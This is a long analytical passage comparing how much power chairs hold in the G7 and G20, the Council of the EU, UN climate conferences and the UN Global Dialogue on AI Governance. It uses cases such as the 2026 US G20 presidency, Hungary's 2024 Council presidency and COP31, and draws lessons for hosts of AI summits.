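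The G7 countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU attends but does not take a turn as chair. The presidency passes to the next country in a fixed order every January, so governments know years ahead who will hold it.

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and leaders started attending during the 2008 financial crisis. It now has 21 members: 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. The countries belong to five regional groups, and the presidency moves between the groups each December under principles leaders agreed at Cannes in 2011. The order is harder to predict than the G7's, and several members want clearer rules for it, according to the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), for which 20 of the 21 members answered a survey. But members also said they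 wanted the G20 to stay informal, without a charter, treaty or permanent secretariat.

Each year's work starts long before the leaders meet. Sherpas meet several times, finance ministries run a separate "finance track", and working groups of officials prepare ministers' meetings. Many of these groups date from earlier presidencies. By 2025 the G20 had more than 20 working groups and several task forces, so a new chair found officials across the G20 already working on subjects it had not chosen.

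The G20 troika is supposed to provide some continuity. The South African Institute of International Affairs dates the troika's adoption to the Cannes summit. In 2026 its members should have been South Africa, the United States and the United Kingdom.

The G7 and G20 work by consensus. The presidency writes the first draft of a joint communiqué, but every member must agree to the final text. A single government can therefore stop the others from issuing a joint text, which it can't do at an AI summit.

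### Slogans, priorities and working groups

A G7 or G20 presidency cannot rename the forum. The G20 kept its name even after it gained a twenty-first member. A presidency can add a slogan, as South Africa did in 2025 with "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability", and it can choose titles for ministers' meetings.

Members accept that the chair should set priorities. South Africa's reviewers found that most members worried about poor continuity from one year to the next. Some proposed that the troika agree on goals covering all three presidencies. But many warned that any bigger role for the troika should respect "the prerogative of each Presidency to set its own agenda".

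From 2022 to 2025, Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa in turn used their G20 presidencies to shape the forum's agenda. The Carnegie Endowment's *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (2025) calls the result an "unprecedented agenda" set by emerging economies. The G20 took on more work on development finance, climate, health, food security and digital policy. Adding a working group seems to have been easier than closing one, and by 2025 members were complaining about overlapping discussions and the burden on their officials.

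The review recommended letting each presidency pause, restart or reorganise working groups after discussion among the sherpas, but a presidency that skips the discussion faces no penalty.

A G7 presidency can also continue work that the previous one started. As chair in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Italy continued the process in 2024, although it was not obliged to.

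### Who belongs and who gets invited

*Who Gets a Seat at the G20?* (Sunny K S, 2026) explains that membership and invitation are separate questions. The presidency can invite extra countries and international organisations, but this does not make them members. By long custom, the presidency also invites every member, whatever it thinks of them.

Russia's removal from the G8 shows that the other members can exclude the country holding the presidency. Russia had belonged since the late 1990s, and in 2014 it held the presidency and planned a June summit in Sochi. After it annexed Crimea in March, the other seven leaders met in The Hague and suspended their participation in the G8 until Russia changed course. In June they met in Brussels instead of Sochi. They needed no rule on expulsion, because they had refused to attend Russia's summit and held their own, though accounts such as Fortune (2025)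 usually say they threw Russia out. Russia had the presidency, the venue and the agenda, but it could not use them once the other members refused to attend.

Australia chaired the G20 in the same year, and its foreign minister, Julie Bishop, raised the possibility of barring President Vladimir Putin from the Brisbane summit. The foreign ministers of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa objected that no single member could determine the G20's character. By October Prime Minister Tony Abbott had taken a similar position, saying that the G20 worked by consensus and that Australia had no right to accept or reject individual members, and Putin attended.

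A presidency can't readmit a former member on its own either. Donald Trump proposed readmitting Russia when he chaired the G7 in 2020, but Britain and Canada opposed it. The pandemic prevented an in-person summit, so nobody found out whether Trump would have invited Putin anyway.

The G20 also admits new members only by general agreement. The African Union had often attended its summits as a guest. In June 2023 Narendra Modi, then the chair, wrote to the other leaders to propose full membership, and they accepted. At the opening of the New Delhi summit in September, Modi invited the union's chair, Azali Assoumani, to take a seat with the members. The presidency let India propose the change and choose when to announce it, but India could not have admitted the African Union alone.

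### When members cannot agree on a text

A G7 or G20 chair that can't get members to agree on a joint communiqué can publish its own account of the meeting, as AI summit hosts do. This looks more like a failure in the G7 and G20, where members expect consensus, but it can also be a sensible plan.

As host of the G7 summit in Kananaskis in June 2025, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney did not seek a single long communiqué. Instead, the leaders agreed on short joint statements on subjects where the United States and the others still had common ground, such as AI, critical minerals and wildfires. Carney covered the rest in a chair's summary. The leaders issued no joint statement on Ukraine, but Carney wrote in the summary that they were exploring all options to put pressure on Russia, including financial sanctions.

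India took a middle course when it chaired the G20. In February 2023, Russia and China rejected two paragraphs about the war in Ukraine at a finance ministers' meeting. India published the text as a "chair's summary and outcome document", with a footnote recording that every other member had agreed to those paragraphs. In September it secured a full leaders' declaration, but only with milder wording that did not condemn Russia by name.

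The United States boycotted South Africa's G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, and the other members adopted a leaders' declaration without it. SAIIA's *The US G20 Presidency* takes this as proof that a state cannot veto a declaration by staying away. Rubio (2025), giving the American government's view in *America Welcomes a New G20*, instead accused South Africa of routinely ignoring American objections to consensus texts and of blocking contributions from the United States and others.

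The two sides defined consensus differently. South Africa didn't have the agreement of every member. It came closer to a text that nobody in the room opposed, though Argentina, which sent its foreign minister, declined to endorse it. South Africa had stretched the G20's custom of consensus shortly before the United States broke a different G20 custom.

### The narrower American agenda

The United States took over the G20 presidency from South Africa in December 2025 and announced three themes: less regulation, affordable and secure energy, and new technologies. It replaced the long list of working groups with four, on growth and deregulation, trade, innovation, and "energy abundance". The finance track continued separately.

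Most G20 members had told South Africa's reviewers that the agenda had become too broad, and most suggested merging, pausing or shelving some of the groups. But they had not asked for a cut this deep, and Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, announced the number of groups twelve days before the first sherpa meeting. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, expected the cuts and advised other members to find a permanent home for a task force that brings health and finance officials together, which would make it harder for a later chair to close.

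France, which was chairing the G7 at the same time, also promised to return its forum to its original purpose. Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* notes that France defined this purpose as cooperation and dialogue, whereas the Trump administration defined the G20's in narrow economic terms. Neither forum has a charter, so each chair has plenty of room to interpret its original purpose.

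Ministers reached some agreement on the smaller agenda. According to the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump*, energy ministers meeting in Houston reached consensus on four texts, and a ministerial meeting on innovation agreed on principles for emerging technologies, alongside initiatives on AI adoption. Trade ministers condemned the use of food as a weapon through coercive trade measures but could not agree on forced labour or industrial overcapacity. The institute concluded that fewer priorities don't necessarily bring more consensus, and the finance track supports this.

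Finance ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. A joint statement requires unanimous support in principle, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Finance Heads Urge End to Imbalance-Fueling Nonmarket Policies* (2026), and China would not give it. The US Treasury instead issued the *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026). Like a communiqué, it uses "we agree" and "we commit" throughout, but a footnote records that "all G20 members present except China" had agreed to it. The word "present" excludes South Africa, which was absent. China objected to four paragraphs, which covered disruption to the world economy, trade imbalances and debt relief.

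When G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta at the end of October, diplomats said a chair's statement had long been planned, according to Lee (2026), in *G20 foreign ministers to end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues*. The ministers disagreed about Ukraine, Iran, American tariffs and the South China Sea, among other things. The chair had chosen the agenda but couldn't keep these disputes out of the meeting.

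### South Africa's missing invitation

Trump announced in November 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the Miami summit. In December, Rubio extended the exclusion to all meetings under the American G20 presidency. South Africa is a founding member of the G20 and held the presidency immediately before the United States. According to *The World Order Is Running on Empty* (Bociurkiw, 2026), no member had previously been kept out of a leaders' summit.

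The American government gave several reasons for barring South Africa. Trump accused the country of persecuting its white minority, including a genocide of white farmers, a claim that the Associated Press calls baseless in Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026). The two governments also quarrelled over the closing ceremony of the Johannesburg summit, where the leader of one host country hands over to the next. The United States had boycotted the summit but offered to send an embassy official to the ceremony. South Africa refused to let its president hand over to someone so junior, and the two governments completed the handover later in an office building.

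Rubio also argued that South Africa was no longer among the 20 largest industrialised economies, and that Poland had joined the top 20 and deserved its "rightful place in the G20". But as Sunny K S points out, G20 membership has never followed economic rankings, and a country does not lose its seat when its ranking falls.

The United States did not need a legal basis to keep South Africa out. Fortune assumed that the State Department would refuse visas to South African officials. Diplomats told Lee that the United States had acted "over the objections of others" in the G20. China backed South Africa's continued participation, according to IANS's *China backs South Africa after US leaves it out of G20 ministerial* (2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called on the United States to invite South Africa.

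South Africa chose not to fight its exclusion. In December 2025 it said it was ready to wait out the year and did not expect other countries to lobby for it, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *U.S. replaces S'Africa with Poland for 2026 summit*. Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the country's ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, was saying it had moved on and was already talking to the next chair, the United Kingdom. South Africa still planned to attend the B20, the G20's business forum, in Washington in November. Its government maintains that it remains a full member of the G20.

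The United States broke the custom of inviting every G20 member by not inviting South Africa, but it formally invited Putin in September, although some members were unhappy about Russia's presence at G20 meetings. In Atlanta, European ministers threatened to boycott the traditional group photograph if the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was in it, and Rubio cancelled the photograph.

### The guest list for Miami

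The leaders' summit is due on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Rubio said on 2 December that 34 countries would attend, including 12 to 14 observers, according to Reuters' *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). The guests Bociurkiw names include Armenia, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Qatar and several European countries, but no African country. The African Union is the continent's only representative.

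At the Seoul summit in 2010, G20 leaders reported broad consensus on inviting no more than five countries from outside the group, at least two of them African. The United States' guest list for the Miami summit meets neither condition. South Africa had already exceeded the five-country limit in 2025, when it had nine guest countries.

Poland's status is unclear. The US Treasury counted it among the guests in Asheville, but by November the American presidency listed it alongside the members, Bociurkiw writes. Russia opposes Polish membership. Trump can seat Poland's president wherever he likes in Miami, but Poland will not become a member until the other members agree.

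The heads of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank regularly attend G20 summits, but the United States has not invited them or the United Nations to its leaders' summit, according to Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026) in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*. In 2025 members had broadly agreed that all three organisations should remain part of the G20's work. The IMF and the World Bank took part in the Asheville meeting, so the United States has excluded them from the leaders' summit but not from all of the year's work.

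### What a determined chair can ignore

Few of the limits on a G7 or G20 presidency can be enforced. The Cannes principles and the limit on guests are written down, but they are promises between leaders, and no court or secretariat checks whether a chair keeps them. The duty to invite every member rests on custom. Abbott could appeal to it in 2014 because governments took it for granted, but this also meant that nobody had worked out what to do if a chair refused to invite a member, so Trump could ignore it in 2025.

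In 2026, the American government was constrained only where it needed something from other governments. It could not admit Poland or get China to drop its objection. It could close working groups, leave out the previous chair and turn away the head of the IMF, because these decisions only required officials in Washington to act, or to do nothing. The troika did not protect South Africa, the previous chair, from being left out. The Lowy Institute warns that doing without the troika would make the G20 more dependent on whoever is in the chair.

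The strongest action the other members can take against a host is to boycott the summit together, as the seven did to Russia in 2014. Boycotting the United States would do them far more harm, and South Africa had not asked them to do it. European ministers were prepared to skip a photograph because of Lavrov, but Lee mentions no similar threat over South Africa in describing the Atlanta meeting.

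Still, fixed membership gave South Africa a claim to a seat, which no government has at an AI summit. A country that Britain did not invite to Bletchley Park had no seat to reclaim. South Africa and other members can call its exclusion a breach, and because the presidency rotates, the American term has a set end date. Britain takes over next and will hold its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. According to Reuters, Britain has privately indicated that it plans to invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank. South Africa says it will attend too. If it does, its exclusion will have lasted one year, but later chairs will know that they can exclude a member.

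## Limits under written rules: the EU Council, UN climate conferences and the UN dialogue on AI

G20 members' right to an invitation rested on custom, which the United States broke. The Council of the European Union, the UN climate conferences and the UN's new dialogue on AI have written rules on who takes the chair, who can add a subject to the agenda and who can attend. These rules still leave the chair more influence than they first appear to.

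### How the Council of the EU binds its chair

Governments of the 27 EU countries take turns chairing the Council of the European Union for six months each. The EU treaties provide for equal rotation but otherwise specify little about what the presidency may do, according to *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, a review of the research by the political scientist Frank Häge. Most of the detail is in the rules that the member governments adopted for themselves, the *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure*.

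Under these rules, presidencies work in groups of three. Before their 18 months begin, the three governments draft a joint programme. They must work closely with the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and consult the next three presidencies about the long-term part. They present the draft at least a month before the period starts, and ministers from all the member states then decide whether to endorse it. An incoming presidency therefore can't replace the programme, although it helped write it.

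Each presidency must also circulate draft agendas for its six months at least a week before its term starts. Denmark did this for the second half of 2025, but the EU's diplomatic service drew up the agendas for foreign ministers' meetings, according to a Council of the European Union note. The High Representative (the EU's foreign policy chief), rather than the rotating presidency, chairs those meetings.

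The presidency then draws up a provisional agenda for each meeting and sends it out at least 14 days beforehand. If a member government or the Commission has asked for an item at least 16 days before the meeting and supplied the documents, the presidency has to include it. Ministers adopt the agenda when they meet. Adding an item at that point requires unanimity, so a single government can stop the presidency from introducing a new subject without notice.

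The Council also has a permanent General Secretariat, whose head the member governments appoint. Its staff draft the minutes, circulate requests for agenda items, advise the presidency and issue passes to meetings. At an AI summit, the host government's officials do all these jobs.

The presidency has little control even over the venue. The Council meets in Brussels, except in April, June and October, when it meets in Luxembourg. Moving a formal meeting elsewhere normally requires a unanimous decision. Presidencies hold informal meetings in their own countries, where ministers can talk but can't adopt laws.

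The presidency's main remaining power is control over timing. Its officials chair most of the working parties in which national experts go through draft laws line by line. The chair can set the order of items, limit speaking time and ask governments to submit amendments in writing by a certain date. The chair also normally decides when to hold a vote. A member can ask for one sooner, but the chair has to hold it only if a majority of members agrees.

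### What other governments did about Hungary

Hungary took over the Council presidency on 1 July 2024. A year earlier, the European Parliament had questioned in a non-binding resolution whether Hungary could do the job credibly, given its record on the rule of law. The EU's national leaders could have changed the order of presidencies by a qualified majority, a vote weighted by population, but did not.

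Within ten days, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had visited Kyiv, Moscow and Beijing on what he called a peace mission. Charles Michel, who then chaired the EU leaders' summits, objected that the rotating presidency had no mandate to deal with Russia on the EU's behalf. Many governments agreed. Orbán could travel as Hungary's prime minister, but they thought the timing made his visit to Vladimir Putin look like an EU initiative.

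In mid-July the Commission responded by announcing that it would send senior officials instead of commissioners to Hungary's informal meetings. Several governments, including those of Sweden, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, also sent lower-ranking representatives. Josep Borrell, the High Representative, moved the late-August meetings of foreign and defence ministers from Budapest to Brussels.

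Hungary kept the presidency until the end of December, and ministers continued formal negotiations in Brussels and Luxembourg under Hungarian chairs. EU leaders travelled to Budapest for a summit in November. In December the member states agreed to lift checks at the land borders of Bulgaria and Romania, which Hungary had made a priority.

The Council's rules allowed the boycott to damage Hungary's prestige without delaying EU laws. Other governments could refuse invitations to Hungary because the Council did its official business elsewhere. At an AI summit, the ceremony and the talks take place in the same building, so a government that wants to snub the host must also miss the talks or send someone junior.

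The Council's rules of procedure also cover little that happens outside the meeting room. They set deadlines for agendas and limit how late a member can propose an item, but they don't restrict where the prime minister of the country holding the presidency can travel. When Orbán went to Moscow in the first week of Hungary's presidency, the other member states had to improvise a response, as the G7 countries had done with Russia in 2014.

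### Who sets the agenda of a climate conference

The annual UN climate conferences bring together the parties to the 1992 UN climate convention, the UNFCCC. Almost every country is a party. The 31st conference, COP31, opened in Antalya, Türkiye, on 9 November 2026 and ended on 22 November, two days late.

The parties to the UNFCCC have never formally adopted their rules of procedure. They disagreed in the 1990s about when to allow votes. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) contains the draft rules, with two competing versions of the voting rule in brackets. The parties have applied the rest of the draft ever since and, without a voting rule, make substantive decisions by consensus. "Adoption of the rules of procedure" was still item 2(b) in UNFCCC's *Agenda as adopted* (2026) for Antalya.

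The presidency doesn't write the agenda alone. The convention's permanent secretariat drafts a provisional agenda in agreement with the president and distributes it at least six weeks before the conference. It has to include:

- items that arise from the convention itself
- items that an earlier conference decided to take up
- items that the last conference didn't finish
- any item that a party proposes before the draft goes out

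A party that misses the deadline can still propose an item before the opening, and the secretariat lists it in a supplement. The parties then adopt the agenda together. They can add, delete, defer or amend items, and they often argue about this on the first day.

In Antalya the parties avoided a long "agenda fight", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Heads of delegation met late the night before, and more discussions took place on the podium just before the opening. Murat Kurum, the Turkish president of the conference, then announced what would happen to each disputed proposal. The parties had no consensus on an item about tripling finance for adaptation to climate change or on one about trade, so both stayed off the agenda, though delegates could raise the subjects elsewhere. Comoros withdrew a proposal on sustainable diets, and two proposed items on mountains became consultations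 run by the presidency.

Kurum probably helped broker these compromises, but couldn't have imposed them. Under the draft rules, the president "remains under the authority of the Conference of the Parties". The president can't speak for their own country while presiding, and a majority of the parties can overturn the president's ruling on a point of order.

The chair has some room for judgement because nobody has defined consensus. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the conference, Patricia Espinosa, declared a package of decisions adopted although Bolivia objected. In Doha two years later, the Qatari president did the same despite a Russian protest. In June 2013, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus responded by demanding a discussion of how the parties take decisions, and held up one of the convention's negotiating bodies for an entire session. "Decision-making in the UNFCCC process" was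 on the agenda again in Antalya, and the parties once more failed to agree on it.

### Observers and the host country agreement

All parties to the UN climate convention may take part in a climate conference, with or without the host's approval. Any organisation qualified in the convention's subjects can apply to the secretariat to attend as an observer, and the parties may admit it unless at least a third of those present object. Unlike the host of an AI summit, the host of a climate conference therefore can't choose which campaigners, universities or business groups attend.

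The host controls the border, so it signs a host country agreement with the UNFCCC secretariat before the conference. These agreements generally require the host to let in everyone with accreditation, issue visas promptly and give delegates legal protection for what they say and do in their official roles. The host also takes on the practical arrangements, including the halls and security.

Countries with a right to attend a UN climate conference still have to pay for their delegates' rooms. Before the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, room prices rose so high that some poorer countries feared they would have to cut their delegations, and African negotiators pressed for a solution. Brazil had no power under the rules to exclude these countries, but its choice of a small city could have had a similar effect.

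### What a climate presidency still controls

One government can host a climate conference while another runs the negotiations. Türkiye and Australia both wanted to host COP31, and in November 2025 they agreed to divide the role. UNFCCC's *Türkiye-Australia Partnership Modalities* (2025) gave Türkiye the venue, the formal presidency and the "action agenda", a programme of voluntary initiatives alongside the negotiations. Australia got "exclusive authority" over the negotiations, including producing draft texts, and would organise a preparatory meeting in the Pacific. If the two disagreed, they would keep consulting until both were satisfied.

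The deal separates powers that AI summit hosts usually hold together. It also suggests what two governments thought worth bargaining over, since Australia accepted a summit on another continent in exchange for control of the drafting.

Once the agenda is settled, the presidency decides how to organise the talks. Halfway through COP31, Kurum announced four tracks for the second week: meetings with ministers, consultations led by the presidency, consultations led by pairs of ministers, and further technical work. Kung (2026), in *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks*, adds that Kurum planned a "Divan", a frank conversation among all the ministers where they would not negotiate texts.

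The presidency can also try to sum up the conference in a general political text, called a "cover decision". Kurum and the Australian minister Chris Bowen proposed an "Antalya pact" in the final hours. The EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it, Carbon Brief reported. The text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance.

In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the collapse mostly on the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that often sides with developing countries, and rely heavily on unnamed sources, but their account is useful on the presidency's role. Negotiators complained that they had seen no new texts for more than two days and suspected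 that the presidency was consulting only rich countries. One reportedly told the Australian team that it could issue a "Presidency declaration" if it wanted, but that a formal decision should contain only what everyone accepted.

AI summit hosts have the same choice between a chair's statement and a declaration, but the rest of a climate conference doesn't depend on it. The pact failed, but parties still agreed on 36 agenda items, according to the presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They also carried over several unfinished items to the next conference, where the draft rules put them back on the agenda automatically.

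Presidencies have the most freedom outside the negotiations, because they can launch pledges there with whichever countries want to join, without needing consensus. The COP31 presidency promoted electrification, and about 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035. Countries that disliked the idea could ignore it, and the presidency still had an achievement to announce. These pledges are the part of the climate process most like AI summit declarations, and they have the same weakness, since the next presidency has no duty to follow them up.

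### What the General Assembly fixed for the AI dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is the closest comparison to the AI summits because it covers the same subject and many of the same governments attend. But its founding text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), came before its first meeting. UN member states adopted it without a vote in August 2025.

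The resolution settles most of the questions that an AI summit's host decides for itself. It names the Dialogue and limits it to civilian uses of AI. The Dialogue meets every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside existing UN events. All governments and "all relevant stakeholders" may take part. Each meeting must include a session for high-level government representatives, thematic discussions, and a report from a new UN scientific panel of 40 experts.

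Member states also listed seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
- making different countries' approaches to governance compatible
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They "identify the main topics" and draft a summary. For 2026 they were the UN ambassadors of Estonia, Rein Tammsaar, and El Salvador, Egriselda López. At the opening, López described the job as a mandate that the members of the General Assembly had decided, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. AI summit hosts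 have no such mandate from other countries.

A written mandate can limit what a forum aims to achieve as well as what its chair can do. Governments were cautious about the Dialogue's outcomes. A June 2025 draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025) provided for negotiations on a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance. Under the weaker final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. During that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue and the panel should continue.

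The resolution also allows states, companies and foundations to make financial contributions, but these have to be public. No international rule obliges Switzerland to disclose who sponsors the Geneva AI summit.

### What the co-chairs decided

The co-chairs, Tammsaar and López, still had a lot of work to do. Consultations began in January 2026 and included six months of regional, thematic and online meetings, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. On 1 April, the co-chairs set out their plans in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*. A group of civil society organisations called the note a "good baseline" in a letter recommending how people outside government should take part, *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (Derechos Digitales, 2026).

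The co-chairs grouped the seven themes into four clusters, according to the UN's website for the Dialogue. They put open-source AI under bridging divides between countries, human oversight under human rights, and safety in the same cluster as the compatibility of national rules. Every theme stayed on the programme, but grouping can change a theme's emphasis. A discussion of open models as a way to help poorer countries will differ from one about whether such models are dangerous.

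The co-chairs also chose who would lead the discussions. Their open call drew 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, according to a June letter on the website of the United Nations (2026). There were only a few places, so a place was probably the most valuable favour the co-chairs could grant. An AI summit host has the same power when it picks co-chairs for its working groups.

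The summary gave the co-chairs more influence over how people would remember the meeting. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they identified four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four is mainly about making AI systems safe, although safe AI comes first on the General Assembly's list. A mandate can guarantee that governments discuss a subject, but not that they agree on it or that the chairs believe they have agreed.

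The official summary records the co-chairs' view that positions on human rights converged. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars published by EJIL: Talk!, concluded instead that the need for an approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions". It found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights in their statements, but that Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not. Both readings are possible, since a government can accept a principle without mentioning it in a short speech.

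Published attendance figures for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance differ. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The higher figure may include people who registered but didn't attend.

On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as the next chairs of the UN dialogue on AI, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They will hold the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the AI summit in Geneva.

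### How far a chair can move results

Political scientists have asked why governments give a chair power that it might use against them. Jonas Tallberg of Stockholm University gives the best-known answer in *The Power of the Chair* (2010), which compares the EU, world trade talks and UN environmental negotiations.

Tallberg starts from three problems that arise when large groups of states negotiate. Their agendas become overcrowded or keep changing, so nothing gets done. Governments hide how far they would compromise, so they may miss a deal that all of them would accept. The group also needs someone to represent it to outsiders. A chair can help with all three by organizing the agenda, brokering compromises and speaking for the group.

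To do this work, the chair needs control over procedure and private knowledge of what each government would accept. It can also use both to pursue its own interests. If several compromises would satisfy everyone, the chair can propose the one it likes best, and the others may accept it because they prefer it to no deal. Tallberg therefore expects chairs to make agreement more likely and to shift its terms in their own favour. How far they can shift the terms depends on the formal rules, such as whether decisions need unanimity and how easily members can amend the chair's proposal.

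Rotation makes the presidency's advantage easier to tolerate, because a government that loses a little under another country's presidency can expect to gain during its own. Most governments that attend AI summits cannot expect a similar gain, because they will probably never host one.

The Council of the EU is a good place to test these ideas because it makes hundreds of decisions and the order in which countries chair it is fixed years ahead. A government can't time its turn to coincide with a law it cares about, so researchers can compare outcomes when a country is in the chair with outcomes when it isn't.

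| Study | Data | What the researcher compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warntjen (2007), *Steering the Union* | Council work on environmental law, 1984–2001 | Legislative activity under presidencies with different priorities | More activity when the presidency cared more about the environment |
| Thomson (2008), *The Council Presidency in the European Union* | Disputed points in EU laws from around 2000 | Distance between each government's position and the final law | Laws ended up closer to the position of the government in the chair at adoption |
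| Häge (2017), *The Scheduling Power of the EU Council Presidency* | Meetings of Council working parties, 1995–2014 | Share of attention that each policy area received | Attention shifted considerably from one presidency to the next |

Andreas Warntjen and Häge both studied what the Council spends its time on. Häge separated the changes in attention that coincide with a change of presidency from longer trends. This matters because a subject like migration may take up more time in a crisis whoever holds the presidency. Enough variation between presidencies remained for Häge to conclude that they have real power over the schedule.

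Robert Thomson studied whether chairing the EU Council helped governments get the outcomes they wanted. In interviews, officials and other experts in Brussels placed each government's position on a disputed point, and the final outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100. The outcome tended to be closer to a government's position when that government held the chair at the time of adoption. Chairing an earlier stage of the negotiations didn't bring the same advantage, which suggests that drafting the last compromise text gives a government more influence than drafting the first.

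The evidence on attention is more convincing than the evidence on results. Although governments can't choose when they hold the presidency, they can time the end of a negotiation. A presidency might hurry to finish a law when the likely compromise already suits it and leave less welcome ones to its successor. That would be a form of power over timing, and the laws adopted during its term would be close to its position even if it hadn't changed their content.

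Either way, the studies found an effect in a forum with a joint programme, agenda deadlines, a permanent staff and voting rules. AI summit hosts face none of these. Four summits are too few for a similar statistical test, but hosts with more freedom probably have at least as much influence over what their meetings discuss. The comparison doesn't extend to influence over what governments do afterwards, because a Council presidency, unlike an AI summit host, helps to make binding law.

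### Dropping a subject in four forums

A host government that wants to drop a subject, perhaps because it threatens an important industry at home, can leave it out of an AI summit's programme and draft declaration. France, for example, left risk thresholds out of its text. Nobody had to approve the omission, and no rule required the next summit to return to the subject.

A G20 presidency can close or suspend the working group that deals with a subject, as the United States did with many groups in 2026. Other members can still raise the subject in meetings and refuse to support a joint text that omits it. If that fails, they can wait for the next presidency, which begins in December.

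In the Council of the EU, the government would have more trouble keeping the subject off the agenda, because any member, or the Commission, can add it by asking 16 days ahead and supplying the documents. Delaying a decision is easier, as Germany showed when it held the presidency in early 1999. The member states were close to agreeing on a law to make car manufacturers pay for recycling old vehicles, and Germany's car industry objected. The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, postponed the decision in March and then opposed the law in June on the orders of Chancellor Gerhard Schröder. Finland took over the presidency on 1 July, and the Council adopted its position on the law before the end of that month, so Germany had delayed it by a few months.

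At a climate conference, the president can't remove an item already on the agenda. Only the parties together can, and they rarely manage it. The agenda in Antalya included a proposal from Russia to amend the convention and one from Papua New Guinea and Mexico to allow votes as a last resort. The parties held both "in abeyance", which meant leaving them on the agenda without discussing them. Carbon Brief describes them as long-standing proposals that are always ignored.

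A new subject is much easier to block. The proposed item on adaptation finance failed because some parties wouldn't accept it, regardless of what the presidency wanted. Under written rules, the chair thus loses the power to exclude a subject, but where consensus is required, every other government gains some of that power. AI summits avoid this problem because the host can put a subject on the programme even if several guests would rather not discuss it.

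### The four powers compared

| Forum | Name | Themes | Guests | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Host chooses | Host chooses | Host chooses | Host drafts; only signatories have to agree |
| G7 and G20 | Fixed, apart from a slogan | Presidency sets priorities | All members by custom, plus the presidency's guests | Presidency drafts; joint texts need every member |
| Council of the EU | Fixed | Three presidencies draft a programme; members and the Commission can add items | All members, and normally the Commission | Commission proposes laws; presidency drafts compromises; members vote |
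| UN climate conferences | Fixed and numbered | Parties adopt the agenda; presidency chooses its own voluntary initiatives | All parties, plus observers unless a third of parties object | Formal decisions need consensus; pledges need only those who join |
| UN dialogue on AI | Fixed | General Assembly set seven; co-chairs choose the main topics | All governments and relevant stakeholders | Co-chairs write a summary; "common understandings" need governments' agreement |

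## What restrains AI summit hosts, and whether they should keep their powers

AI summit hosts have no rules of procedure, but other governments and companies limit what they can do. A host may have to share the chair with another country. It also inherits projects from earlier hosts, and it can't achieve much unless the countries and companies with the most advanced AI attend.

### What co-hosts kept

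The video conference that South Korea agreed to co-host was originally meant to review progress since Bletchley and discuss the agenda for France, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*. By May 2024 it had become a two-day summit with innovation and inclusivity on the agenda.

Britain kept much of the control over the Seoul summit. Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session with Yoon, and Donelan co-hosted the ministers' meeting with Lee. Britain also appointed two of its own officials, Imran Shafi of the technology ministry and Sunak's AI adviser, Henry de Zoete, to lead preparations. The UK government gave the title of the leaders' session as "Building upon the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", which reads like a British title joined to a Korean one. Some participants had to report on how they were keeping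 the safety promises they had made at Bletchley.

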